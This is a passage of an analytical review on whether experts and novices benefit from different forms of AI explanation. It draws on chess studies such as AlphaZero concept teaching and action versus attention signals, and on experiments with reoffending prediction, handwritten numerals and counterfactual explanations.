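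Bayer and colleagues reached nearly the opposite view, that explanations matter most for experts. Both views can be true if experts need reasons before they will trust a move but don't need them to understand a fork. Whether experts can learn from an AI system then depends on whether it has information they lack.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and came to play better than any human, so strong players wanted to learn from it. After it beat the chess engine Stockfish in a match, DeepMind invited the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Woman International Master, to analyse it, according to The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*. People who study an engine's games may mostly notice ideas they already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*,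 Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead searched the program's internal representations for ideas that human players might lack.

Their method starts from a choice that AlphaZero made. In a given position, the program prefers one line of play, meaning a sequence of moves and replies, and rejects others. Each position along a line has its own list of numbers inside the network. The researchers looked for a set of weights v that gives the preferred line a higher total at every step:

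v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers for the position at step t of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the list for the same step of a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying two lists term by term and adding the products. In an invented example where z⁺ₜ is (3, 1) and z⁻ₜ is (1, 1), the weights (1, 0) give a total of 3 for the preferred line and 1 for the rejected one. Many sets of weights could satisfy the condition, so Schut and colleagues use the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which makes most of the weights zero, and call it a concept. If the plan was to avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reverse the inequality.

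To favour advanced concepts, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught by training an earlier, weaker version on example positions and checking whether it improved on new ones. This test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers dropped 27.1% of the rest because mathematical patterns in human games could account for them about as well as those in AlphaZero's games.

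The remaining concepts had no names, so the researchers could represent each one only by prototypes, positions in which the same concept explained AlphaZero's preferred line. In one prototype, White's natural move is bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a terrible exchange, and come out ahead, which would not work without the pawn on h6.

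*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names the four grandmasters who took part as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but the results are anonymous. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, without a label or description of the ideas. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

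| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved. The player who had missed AlphaZero's bishop move improved from zero to two out of four on that concept. Across the 13 concepts, performance rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

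Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Players improved on eight concepts and got worse on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. Because each change is a whole number of puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors from zero instead of seven, which is still respectable for such a small experiment.

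The cause of the gain is less clear, because the experiment had no comparison group. When the researchers trained the weaker version of AlphaZero, they also trained a copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and the copy improved much less. No grandmasters were given random positions to study in the same way. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen surprising moves may start looking for surprising moves, whatever concept they illustrate. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with top players, who routinely search for such moves. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

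If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they did so from very little material. Experts may be especially good at this because they store familiar arrangements of pieces as single units, so they can compare two positions that a beginner would see as dozens of separate pieces. The experiment can't confirm that explanation because it included no beginners. It also didn't compare different forms of explanation.

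### Reasons for beginners, examples for grandmasters

These studies gave feature-like reasons to ordinary players and example positions to grandmasters, and none of them compared the two forms in the same players. They therefore don't show that beginners need reasons and experts need examples, which would be the opposite of the Quizbowl result. The researchers chose which form each group received. Das and Chernova chose words because they wanted explanations that non-experts could follow. Schut and colleagues chose positions partly because their concepts were hard to describe, and they warn that their own verbal summaries may not capture the concepts fully.

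The form of explanation therefore varied along with what the players had to learn. A fork can be named and defined in one sentence, but nobody has a sentence for AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre that would let a player recognise it in a new position. Grandmasters might also learn faster from a verbal explanation if one existed, and beginners might learn forks just as well from four solved positions.

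A fair test would need material that both groups can understand and neither has mastered. Forks are too familiar to grandmasters and AlphaZero's concepts too hard for beginners, but players rated 1,400 and 2,000 could both learn something about rook endgames. Each player could study one theme through written reasons and another through solved positions, with the theme for each form chosen at random, and then try 20 new positions on each theme. If players solve about half of them, chance alone would give the difference between a player's two scores a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Two hundred rated players are much easier to find than 200 radiologists. With 100 players in each rating group, the interaction between rating and form of explanation would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, or somewhat more once real differences between individuals are included.

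## Chess players told the best move or only warned that a move matters

Researchers have made better use of chess ratings to study the simpler question of how much an AI should tell a player. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 300 players from 55 countries for their working paper *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*. The players ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held official master titles.

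The players, who differed greatly in strength, competed in full games. In some games, an AI tool revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked such moments as important, and the player had to find the move. In the rest, players had no help.

Neither kind of help is an explanation. A revealed move is AI advice without a reason, and a warning doesn't even recommend anything.

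A warning can be useful even if it doesn't include the best move. In many positions several moves are about equally good, so thinking for five minutes instead of ten seconds gains a player little. A player who gets a warning learns that this isn't one of those positions. Chess puzzles reveal the same information, which is one reason players solve combinations in puzzle books that they would miss in a game.

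### A better move, then weaker play

Players chose better moves when the AI revealed them, but then made more mistakes and took longer on the following moves, which they played without help. Poulidis and colleagues call this the "uncharted waters" effect. Warnings that a move mattered improved that move by less, but play after a warning was stronger too. Overall, players did better with either kind of help than with none. The researchers describe these results in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, which gives the direction of each effect but not its size.

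They think revealed moves interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. One participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." This would also explain the slower play, since a player who is told to sacrifice a rook must then work out the reason for the move and the likely replies, which a player who found it alone would already have done.

The problem could also be the position that the recommended move leads to. An engine's best move may depend on a follow-up that the player can't find, whereas the player's own, slightly worse move would have led to a position they understood. If the problem is lost effort, the AI could give a reason for the move or make the player think first, but if it is the position, the AI should recommend a different move. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it didn't test revealing a move with a reason.

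### What the 70% is a fraction of

For expert players, a warning that a move mattered gave over 70% of the benefit of being told the best move. Less experienced players gained less from warnings and often needed more explicit help.

The 70% is a fraction of what experts gained when the AI revealed the move. If both gains are measured from games without help, the calculation is:

(result with warnings − result without help) / (result with revealed moves − result without help)

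Suppose experts score 50% without help, 57% with warnings and 60% with revealed moves. Warnings then raise the score by 7 points and revealed moves by 10, so warnings provide 70% of the gain from revealed moves. This doesn't mean that experts found the best move 70% of the time.

Poulidis and colleagues don't specify in the article whether "benefit" refers to the flagged move or to the whole game, and the choice could change the figure considerably. Suppose a revealed move gains a player 1 pawn immediately but leads to later mistakes that lose 0.3 pawns, while a warning gains 0.5 pawns immediately and another 0.1 later. The warning then provides 50% of the revealed move's benefit on the flagged move, but 86% (0.6/0.7) over the whole game.

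A high percentage may also reflect how little experts gain from being told a move they would often have found anyway. In this invented case, a warning helps an expert and a novice by exactly the same amount:

| | Finds the best move without help | With a warning | With the move revealed | Warning's share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60% | 88% | 100% | 28/40 = 70% |
| Novice | 20% | 48% | 100% | 28/80 = 35% |

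The percentage alone therefore doesn't establish that experts use warnings better. The researchers claim that they do, but they give no figure for novices to compare with the 70% and don't say what rating makes a player an expert. If they meant only titled players, the estimate is based on 36 people.

It is still plausible that experts gain more from warnings than novices do, because a warning makes players search for longer and what they find depends on what they are able to see. In a study of more than 12 million online games, Russek (2025) found that players thought for longer in positions where thinking was more beneficial, and that this was especially true of stronger players. Experts therefore already have some sense of which moves matter, so they might need warnings less. If they still gain more from them, it is probably because they can turn extra thought into better moves.

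The Quizbowl crossover may also have depended on how much each aid revealed about the answer, since the retrieved passages often came close to giving it and the highlights did not. A fair comparison of feature-based and example-based explanations would need the two to be equally informative.

The chess result is milder than the expertise reversal effect found in research on teaching, where guidance that helps beginners stops helping experts or even hinders them. Experts still seem to have gained more from being told the best move than from being warned that a move mattered. The AI's moves were highly accurate, so the experiment can't show whether experts are better than novices at rejecting bad ones.

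### Recommending a move the player can follow up

If the best move leads to a position that a player can't handle, the AI could recommend an easier move. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to choose such moves. Its experiment varied the recommended move across players of different ratings and included no explanations.

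An engine such as Stockfish rates a move on the assumption that both sides will play almost perfectly afterwards. Narayanan and colleagues rate it by the result to expect if a player of a given strength carries on from there. They define two quantities, using the usual scoring of games:

- Q(s, a) is the player's expected score if move a is played in position s and the player then continues without help.
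- V(s) is the player's expected score if they also choose the move in position s themselves.

The gain from an intervention is Q(s, a) − V(s). If the AI can help only once in a game, it should recommend the move with the highest Q, ideally in the position where the gain is largest. A perfect player never gains anything, because they would choose the best move anyway.

An invented position shows how this can lead to a different recommendation. A sacrifice wins by force if the player then finds four difficult moves in a row, but any slip loses the game. A weak player who finds each move 70% of the time wins with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.24. A strong player who finds each one 97% of the time wins with probability 0.97⁴, or 0.89. The player could instead exchange queens and reach a simple endgame.

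| | Perfect play | Weak player | Strong player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| Exchange of queens | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Exchanging queens can be worth more than 0.50 to a human because the opponent makes mistakes too. Suppose that, without advice, the weak player would sacrifice 10% of the time, exchange queens 20% of the time, and otherwise play a quiet move worth 0.40. The player's expected score without advice, V, is then 0.1 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.40, or about 0.43. Recommending the exchange raises that score by 0.22. Recommending the sacrifice, which is the engine's move and objectively winning, lowers it by 0.19.

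To estimate these values for real positions, Narayanan and colleagues trained a neural network on 256 million positions from Lichess games. The network takes a player's rating as one of its inputs and predicts which moves a player of that strength is likely to make and how the game is likely to end.

The first test of the method was a simulation on 100,000 positions at each of five ratings. A single recommendation chosen for the player's strength led to better results than Stockfish's move at every rating. The advantage was over 2 percentage points for players rated 800 but only about 0.3 points for those rated 2,400, who are better able to carry out Stockfish's plans. The simulation was somewhat circular, because the network that chose the recommended moves also played the rest of the game.

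When the AI could intervene repeatedly, the advantage of the easier moves depended on how often it did so. They were better for simulated players rated 800 even when the AI replaced up to half of the player's moves, but for those rated 2,400 only when it replaced up to about 5%. With very frequent help, Stockfish's moves were better at every rating, which makes sense because the engine can then play the follow-up moves itself.

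### Six hundred games with real players

Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 players through local chess clubs. Each played 30 fast games against the network, starting from mid-game positions. In a random third of the games, the last move on the board was Stockfish's choice. In another third it was the move chosen for the player's strength, and in the rest it was the move a human had originally played.

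Players rated below 2,000 did significantly better after the move chosen for their strength than after either of the other moves. Among the seven weakest players, rated between 800 and 1,600, the advantage over Stockfish's move was more than 35 percentage points. Among the seven strongest, rated between 2,000 and 2,400, there was no detectable difference.

The contrast between these groups is large for such a small study. The seven players in each group played ten games of each kind, or 70 games per kind, so the difference between two kinds of move has a standard error of at most about 8.5 points within each group. If the gap among the strongest players was close to zero, the two groups' gaps differ by about three standard errors. However, this calculation treats the games as independent, and seven players is a small sample.

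These players took over after the move had been played, whichever kind it was, so they didn't have to think about it. Laziness in finding the move therefore can't explain why the weaker players did worse after Stockfish's choice. The difficulty of the resulting positions probably does, which makes it more likely that difficult positions contributed to the "uncharted waters" effect, at least among weaker players.

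But the researchers chose positions where their network predicted an advantage of at least 20 points for the easier move. In ordinary positions the expected advantage was so small that they might have needed tens of thousands of games to detect it. The experiment shows that the best move can be a bad recommendation for a weak player, but it doesn't show that this happens often.

Choosing positions this way may also have affected the comparison between strong and weak players. Some positions will have qualified only because the network's prediction was wrong. Narayanan and colleagues point out that strong players' moves are particularly hard to model, so these errors may have been more common for them. The strongest players may have shown no benefit partly because the network wrongly predicted which positions they would find difficult.

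The researchers also found that an exposed enemy king was strongly associated with interventions for weak players but not for strong ones, possibly because strong players already know how to finish an attack. This fits Das and Chernova's finding that beginners won more games after reading rationales that could mention checkmate. The difference between weak and strong players also suggests that the content that makes an explanation useful may depend on skill, whatever its form. A strong player might gain nothing from a sentence or an example about attacking the king.

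### Good advice that players didn't take

In the value-aware experiment, the recommended move was already on the board, so players could not reject it. Tournament players who have a choice may ignore much of the advice they get. *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports a study of 102 players at tournaments in Lebanon. The study varied the quality of the advice and compared stronger with weaker players, but the advisers were human and gave no explanations.

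For each of 20 positions, players judged whether White or Black had the advantage and whether it was worth 0.7 or 2.4 pawns. They had eight minutes for the first ten positions, then saw an adviser's answers and had four minutes to revise their own. They repeated this with ten more positions and a different adviser. One adviser was an International Master, the title below grandmaster, who was right on 75% of the positions. The other was a casual player who was right on 15%, which is worse than guessing among the four possible answers.

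Bouacida and colleagues divided the players into a stronger and a weaker half. The table shows the results for the master's advice. Its last row shows how much more players would have gained, on average, if they had taken an adviser's answer whenever the adviser was more likely to be right than they were.

| | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the advice | 41.2% | 32.9% |
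| Right after the advice | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Gain | 9.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Further gain missed | 22.0 points | 30.0 points |

Both halves improved by the same amount, so the advice did not narrow the gap between them. Bouacida and colleagues attribute this largely to weaker players losing more when they ignored good advice. A simpler description also fits their figures. Both halves would have reached about 73% by following the rule. The weaker half started 8 points lower and gained the same amount, so it necessarily fell about 8 points further short of that level.

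The weaker players weren't more stubborn either. When they knew the master's rating and disagreed with the master's answer, they kept their own 47% of the time, compared with 53% for the stronger half. But they compromised more often, moving closer to the master's answer without adopting it in 12% of these disagreements, compared with 2.5% for the stronger half. Since only one of the four answers was correct, a compromise could be right only if the master was wrong.

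The gap may still have narrowed somewhat. The main test could reliably detect only a difference of about 6 points or more, and the observed difference was 2. In one regression, a player rated 500 points lower gained an estimated 9 points more from having the master as a known adviser instead of the casual player. The standard error was 6 points, so the true effect could be zero or quite large.

Players might also have followed a computer more readily than a human adviser. Bouacida and colleagues used human advisers partly because chess players regard engine analysis as the gold standard, and the researchers themselves used engine evaluations as the correct answers. In the experiment by Poulidis and colleagues, where the advice came from a trusted AI, at least one player admitted to following it without thinking. Players in Lebanon also had to write down an answer before seeing the advice,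 which may have made them reluctant to change it.

Bouacida and colleagues told some players only that their adviser was equally likely to be the master or the casual player. They found no evidence that these players could tell good advice from bad, even though all of them played in tournaments. The advice was a number, with no reason or similar position to support it, so players could check it only by evaluating the position again in half the original time.

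## Comparing tasks people know with tasks they do not

Researchers who have no measure of skill, such as chess ratings, and can't recruit people of different skill levels sometimes use familiarity with a task as a proxy for expertise. They give ordinary people one task they know and another they don't.

Such participants are plentiful and cheap to recruit, and researchers can assign them to tasks at random. Random assignment evens out differences between people, such as the enthusiasm of the Quizbowl experts.

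### Predicting reoffending and forest cover

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared four forms of explanation on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants reported more prior knowledge of the reoffending task than of the forestry task. The study varied familiarity with the task and the form of explanation, but it did not compare experts with novices in either subject.

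Some participants saw the model's prediction without an explanation, and the rest saw it with one of four forms. The invented loan application shows how these differ:

| Form | What the loan officer would see |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Across all applicants, late payments matter most to the model |
| Feature contribution | This applicant's late payments add 0.9 towards default, and the steady job takes off 0.7 |
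| Nearest neighbours | Four past applicants with similar records |
| Counterfactual | The bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had made no late payments |

The first two are feature-based, although feature importance describes the model in general and not the case at hand. Nearest neighbours are example-based.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Software finds one by searching for a case that is close to the real one but gets a different output from the model. In the loan model, the applicant's two late payments add 0.45 each to the total. Without one of them, the total falls from 0.5 to 0.05, which is still a 51% chance of default. Without both, it falls to −0.4, or 40%. If the bank refuses anyone above 50%, only removing both reverses the decision. Cutting the applicant's debt from 42% of income to below 7% would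 also reverse it, so the software has to select which change to report. A counterfactual names features, as a feature-based explanation does, but it does so by describing another case, which may never have existed.

Each participant made predictions for 32 cases, giving a first answer, seeing the model's prediction, and then giving a final answer. The model was confident about some cases and unsure about others. Wang and Yin set three tests for a good explanation:

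- It should improve people's understanding of the model, which the researchers measured with factual questions and self-ratings at the end.
- It should help people recognise when the model is uncertain.
- It should help people calibrate their trust, so that they neither trust the model too much nor too little.

For predicting reoffending, feature contribution passed more of the tests than the other forms of explanation. According to *Guided By AI* (2024), it made people aware of the model's uncertainty and helped them calibrate their trust. Two of the four forms improved calibration on reoffending, but none did on forest cover, where many failed all three tests.

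The journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), reports three experiments and includes a more complex model. Feature contribution still did best on the familiar task with this model. If each experiment paired one task with one model, at least one of the four combinations of task and model was not tested, so the evidence about complex models may not extend to the unfamiliar task.

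These results suggest an interaction but not a crossover. People who knew something about the subject benefited most from feature contributions. Hardly any explanation helped people who knew little, whereas the Quizbowl novices seemed to benefit most from examples. These results make sense if people use feature contributions by comparing the model's reasons with their own beliefs. Someone who doesn't know whether altitude favours spruce can't tell whether a model gives altitude too much weight.

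The difference between the tasks may be partly because fewer people took part in the forest cover experiment. If the five groups in each experiment were equal in size, each had about 156 people for reoffending and 112 for forest cover. If an explanation worked equally well on both tasks and the scores were equally spread out, an 80% chance of passing a test on reoffending would correspond to only a 66% chance on forest cover.

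Passing these tests also doesn't guarantee complementary performance. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) lists this experiment among many in which people with AI advice rarely did better than the AI alone.

### Numerals in two scripts

Ford and Keane matched their two tasks more closely. They asked 96 native English speakers to judge a neural network's readings of handwritten numerals. Some numerals were the Arabic ones used in English, and others were in Kannada, a script of southern India that the participants were unlikely to know. Everyone judged both scripts, some starting with Arabic numerals and others with Kannada. Every reading came with three examples from the training data, so the experiment varied familiarity but not the form of explanation.

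The researchers found the examples by pairing the neural network with a simpler program that looks up similar past cases. The program takes its weights from the network, so features that strongly influenced the network's output also count heavily in the search.

An invented case with two features, slant and loop size, shows why the weights matter. The new numeral has a slant of 0.8 and a loop size of 0.9. One training image has the same slant but a loop size of 0.4, and another has the same loop size but a slant of 0.2. Without weights, the first image is closer, since it differs by 0.5 and the second by 0.6. If the network gives loop size three times as much weight as slant, the first image's difference grows to 1.5 and the second image becomes the closer one. The person then sees an example that matches the new numeral in loop size, the feature with more weight in the network.

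The network was right about 96% of the time on both scripts, so Ford and Keane ran it repeatedly to collect enough errors. They chose 21 numerals in each script, 12 that the network had read correctly and 9 that it had misread, and matched the two sets for how closely the images resembled a standard version of each numeral. Participants saw the labelled standard versions before starting each script. They then rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that each reading was correct and how helpful the examples were.

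| | Arabic | Kannada |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived correctness, right readings | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Perceived correctness, wrong readings | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Right readings that people recognised as right | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong readings that people recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of examples, right readings | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of examples, wrong readings | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Response time, right readings | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
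| Response time, wrong readings | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

Unfamiliarity hurt people's judgments most when the network was wrong. The percentages for correct readings exclude some judgments, apparently those where people chose the neutral midpoint of the scale. If the percentages for wrong readings do too, people accepted the network's answer in 57% of their non-neutral judgments of misread Kannada numerals, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

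Participants may still have sensed a problem when Kannada numerals were misread. Ford and Keane write that people accepted these errors quickly, but participants spent about two seconds longer on misread numerals than on correctly read ones. Someone who has never learned the script can see that two shapes differ without knowing whether they are different numbers or the same number in different handwriting.

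The helpfulness ratings are harder to interpret, because people found examples most helpful where they needed the least help, when the system had read an Arabic numeral correctly. Ford and Keane suggest that people may call an explanation helpful when they can easily see that the answer is right. Ratings of trust in the system did not differ significantly between the scripts, even though people were much worse at catching its errors in the unfamiliar script.

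Everyone who judged the numerals saw examples, so the experiment can't show whether examples helped with either script. Ford and Keane nevertheless conclude that examples help people judge correct readings of unfamiliar numerals. They also describe an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues that included people who saw no examples, though it used only Arabic numerals. There, the people who saw examples judged the network's errors to be less wrong than the other group did. Examples can evidently make a mistake look more reasonable even to someone who has read the numerals since childhood, much as three photographs of the same wrong species persuaded experienced birders.

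### The same cases under different labels

The most thorough way to match two tasks is to use the same cases for both. Celar and Byrne (2023) did this in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, using two imaginary apps. SafeLimit judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, and ChemSafe judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. They created the chemical cases by relabelling the alcohol cases. Body weight became an exposure limit, units of alcohol became pH, and a full or empty stomach became a technical rating. The numbers and the rule connecting them to the answer stayed the same.

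The four experiments, with 720 participants in total, varied how familiar the task was and whether the explanation was causal or counterfactual. The causal explanations, such as "under the limit because he drank on a full stomach", were close to feature-based explanations. The counterfactual ones had the same content, as in "over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach". Neither form showed other cases from the training data, so the experiments didn't test example-based explanations.

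Participants first read 16 decisions with explanations. They then faced 16 new cases without the app and either predicted its decision or decided for themselves whether they would drive or handle the chemical. The app's decisions and explanations were right in half of the experiments, and the researchers reversed them in the other half. The table shows how often people's answers agreed with the app's, where guessing would give 50%.

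| | Alcohol | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| App right, people predicted its decision | 66% | 56% |
| App right, people made their own decision | 63% | 57% |
| App wrong, people predicted its decision | 42% | 52% |
| App wrong, people made their own decision | 43% | 53% |

A rough calculation can separate what people already knew from what they learned. Suppose that prior knowledge moves people *a* points from 50% towards the true answer, and that studying the app moves them *b* points towards the app's answer. These add up when the app is right and oppose each other when it is wrong. For the alcohol predictions, that gives two equations:

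50 + a + b = 66  
50 − a + b = 42

The solution is a = 12 and b = 4 for the alcohol predictions, and a = 2 and b = 4 for the chemical ones. People who made their own decisions learned 3 points from the alcohol app and 5 from the chemical one. Familiarity therefore seems to have added to what people already knew, without helping them learn more from the explained cases. The calculation assumes that the two influences add up, and it compares different groups of people. The 4 points also can't be credited to the explanations, since everyone received explanations.

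Prior knowledge did affect how people judged the explanations. When the app was right, people rated the alcohol explanations more helpful than the chemical ones. When it was wrong, they rated the alcohol explanations less helpful than the chemical ones, presumably because most people know that drinking on an empty stomach doesn't keep a driver under the limit, but don't know enough about chemical ratings to recognize a false statement about one.

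Celar and Byrne measured helpfulness, accuracy and confidence, and in none of the experiments did the difference between causal and counterfactual explanations depend on familiarity. This is evidence against the idea that people need different forms of explanation for familiar and unfamiliar topics, but it doesn't rule out a moderate difference. The reported statistics imply that the first experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an interaction in accuracy only if the interaction was about 10 points or larger.

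Counterfactuals did have some advantages in both topics. In the first experiment, people found them more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's decisions no better. In the second, people who had read counterfactuals made somewhat more accurate decisions of their own. That advantage came from cases where the true answer was reassuring, such as being under the limit, and the counterfactual mentioned the bad outcome. When the answer was alarming, the causal explanation mentioned the bad outcome and worked better.

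Counterfactuals also had mixed results in experiments that didn't vary familiarity. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne found that 127 people preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations but predicted an AI's decisions equally well with either. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues had 236 people estimate house prices with AI advice. Only counterfactuals that gave a range of values, rather than a single value, led to significantly better estimates than no explanation, although the forms did not differ significantly from each other. The result held when the researchers controlled for whether participants had recently bought a house, but controlling for experience doesn't test whether experienced buyers benefit from a different form than other people.

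### Does familiarity work as a substitute?

The experiments on reoffending and numerals compared only one familiar task with one unfamiliar task. Results can change between tasks for many reasons. For example, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) reports that charts led to more trust and satisfaction than examples in one subject area but not in another.

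If the benefit of an explanation varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 4 points, for reasons unrelated to familiarity, the difference between any two tasks has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or 5.7 points. Adding participants does not reduce this variation. With ten familiar and ten unfamiliar tasks, the difference between the two averages would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

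Difficulty, rather than familiarity, may explain differences between tasks. Raees and Papangelis point out that studies of reliance often ignore difficulty, even though people without expertise tend to rely more on AI advice as tasks become more complex. Stakes also differ, and people may examine a model's reasons more carefully when a wrong prediction could keep a defendant in prison than when it concerns a patch of forest. Model accuracy matters too, because trusting a model that is usually right has different consequences from trusting one that often fails. Ford and Keane matched accuracy between their scripts, and Celar and Byrne kept the cases identical.

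Celar and Byrne's solution also has a drawback. ChemSafe's rule was really about alcohol, so a professional chemist would have had no useful knowledge of it either. The chemical cases show how people reason when nothing they know applies, whereas real novices usually know a little about their task, and some of what they know is wrong.

"Familiar" tasks also involve very different kinds of knowledge. English speakers have practised reading Arabic numerals all their lives and are nearly perfect at it, so they are experts in that narrow sense. Most people know about crime from news and conversation. They rarely make predictions about particular defendants and find out whether they were right, so their confidence may exceed their skill. A judge or probation officer might use feature contributions quite differently from a member of the public.

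Current research still uses familiarity in this loose way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measures "car-domain expertise" with one question about how familiar people are with assessing used-car prices. Someone who has bought several cars could give themselves the top score even if they judge prices badly.

The missing comparisons would not be hard to arrange. Foresters could do the forest-cover task, and people who read both Kannada and Arabic numerals could judge both scripts. If the Kannada readers caught errors equally well in both scripts, the English speakers' trouble with Kannada would be due to unfamiliarity. If they also did worse on Kannada, its numerals may be easier to confuse.

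### Knowing one case and not the next

Another approach is to keep the task the same and ask people how well they know each case. *Show me the evidence* (2026) did this in a fact-checking experiment with AI advice. It varied the explanations but measured familiarity rather than assigning it. People had no prior knowledge of 58% of the claims and full knowledge of only 2.5%, so the comparison is mostly between no knowledge and a little.

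People rated explanations of the AI's verdict as more useful than no explanation only for claims new to them. Familiarity did not detectably change how often they agreed with the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports identical percentages, so it evidently uses the same data rather than replicating the result. It also reports that people relied more on their own knowledge when they knew something about a claim.

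This seems to conflict with the reoffending and forest-cover results, where explanations helped people more on the subject they knew. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also seems to conflict with those results, because its explanations helped people judge AI answers to questions they could not solve themselves. The kind of explanation may explain the conflict. A list of weights is useful only to someone who can judge the weights, while a written explanation can supply facts the reader lacks, as the retrieved passages did in Quizbowl. The fact-checking result is also about how useful people found the explanations, which may differ from how much the explanations helped them.

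When a study asks people which claims they recognise, those claims may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being easier to check or more politically charged. A better-controlled method is to teach some participants about the task and compare them with others who get no teaching. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) shows that a little preparation can help a lot. Its lay participants practised predicting people's incomes and could consult statistics on the subject, and they were only about 10% less accurate than the model.

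Everyone in that study had the same preparation, but Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns that came closer to the ideal. Non-experts made investments with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong, and one group also read why each factor mattered to the decision. That group trusted the assistant less and made fewer risky investments, sometimes against its advice. Researchers could combine this kind of teaching with different forms of explanation to test whether knowledge changes which form works best, though people who had read a few facts about lending would still know much less than an experienced lender.

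## Examples against features when expertise is not varied

To judge claims that experts and novices need different forms of explanation, we need to know how the forms compare for people in general. If examples beat features by 10 points for a typical user, experts could differ considerably from that user and still do better with examples. If the two forms are about equal on average, even a small difference between groups could mean that each does better with a different form. Several experiments have compared the forms without varying expertise, but their results differ on how the forms compare on average.

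### Guessing incomes and professions

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared example-based and feature-based explanations in sessions with 26 people, mostly engineers, researchers and doctoral students. It did not vary expertise. Half of the participants used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and guessed whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

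The feature-based explanations came from LIME. They appeared as a bar chart of weights for incomes and as coloured words for biographies. The example-based explanations showed the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer.

After some practice, each person judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same 16 cases with AI advice while thinking aloud, eight with each form of explanation. The advice was right for five of the eight cases with each form.

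| | Alone | With features | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |
| Both tasks, advice right | 70.4% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Both tasks, advice wrong | 44.2% | 20.5% | 43.6% |

The last two rows combine the counts that Chen and colleagues give for each task. The AI alone scored 62.5% on these cases, so people achieved complementary performance on both tasks with examples, but not on the income task with features. People did equally well with either form of explanation when the AI's advice was right. Examples were better only when the advice was wrong. In those cases, people with examples did about as well as they had alone, while people with features did less than half as well.

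These figures come from only 78 decisions with wrong advice for each form of explanation. If the decisions were independent, the 23-point gap would be about three standard errors, but the overall gap of 8.7 points between the forms would be 1.9. Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory, and their regressions compared each form with working alone, not with the other form.

They conclude that features increased overreliance, but every participant who received AI advice also received an explanation. Wrong advice would probably have lowered accuracy even without one. The results suggest that people follow wrong advice more often with features than with examples, but not that features are worse than advice without an explanation.

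The complementary performance also depends on how many of the AI's errors the researchers included. On a normal mix of cases, the income model was right 80.8% of the time and the biography model 75.4%. If people had responded to right and wrong advice on that mix as they did in the study, their accuracy with examples would have been 0.908 × 0.808 + 0.385 × 0.192, or 80.7%, on incomes and 75.8% on biographies. Both figures are almost the same as the AI's accuracy alone. With features, people would have scored about 73% on either task, so examples would still have been better.

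### Three routes to overruling the AI
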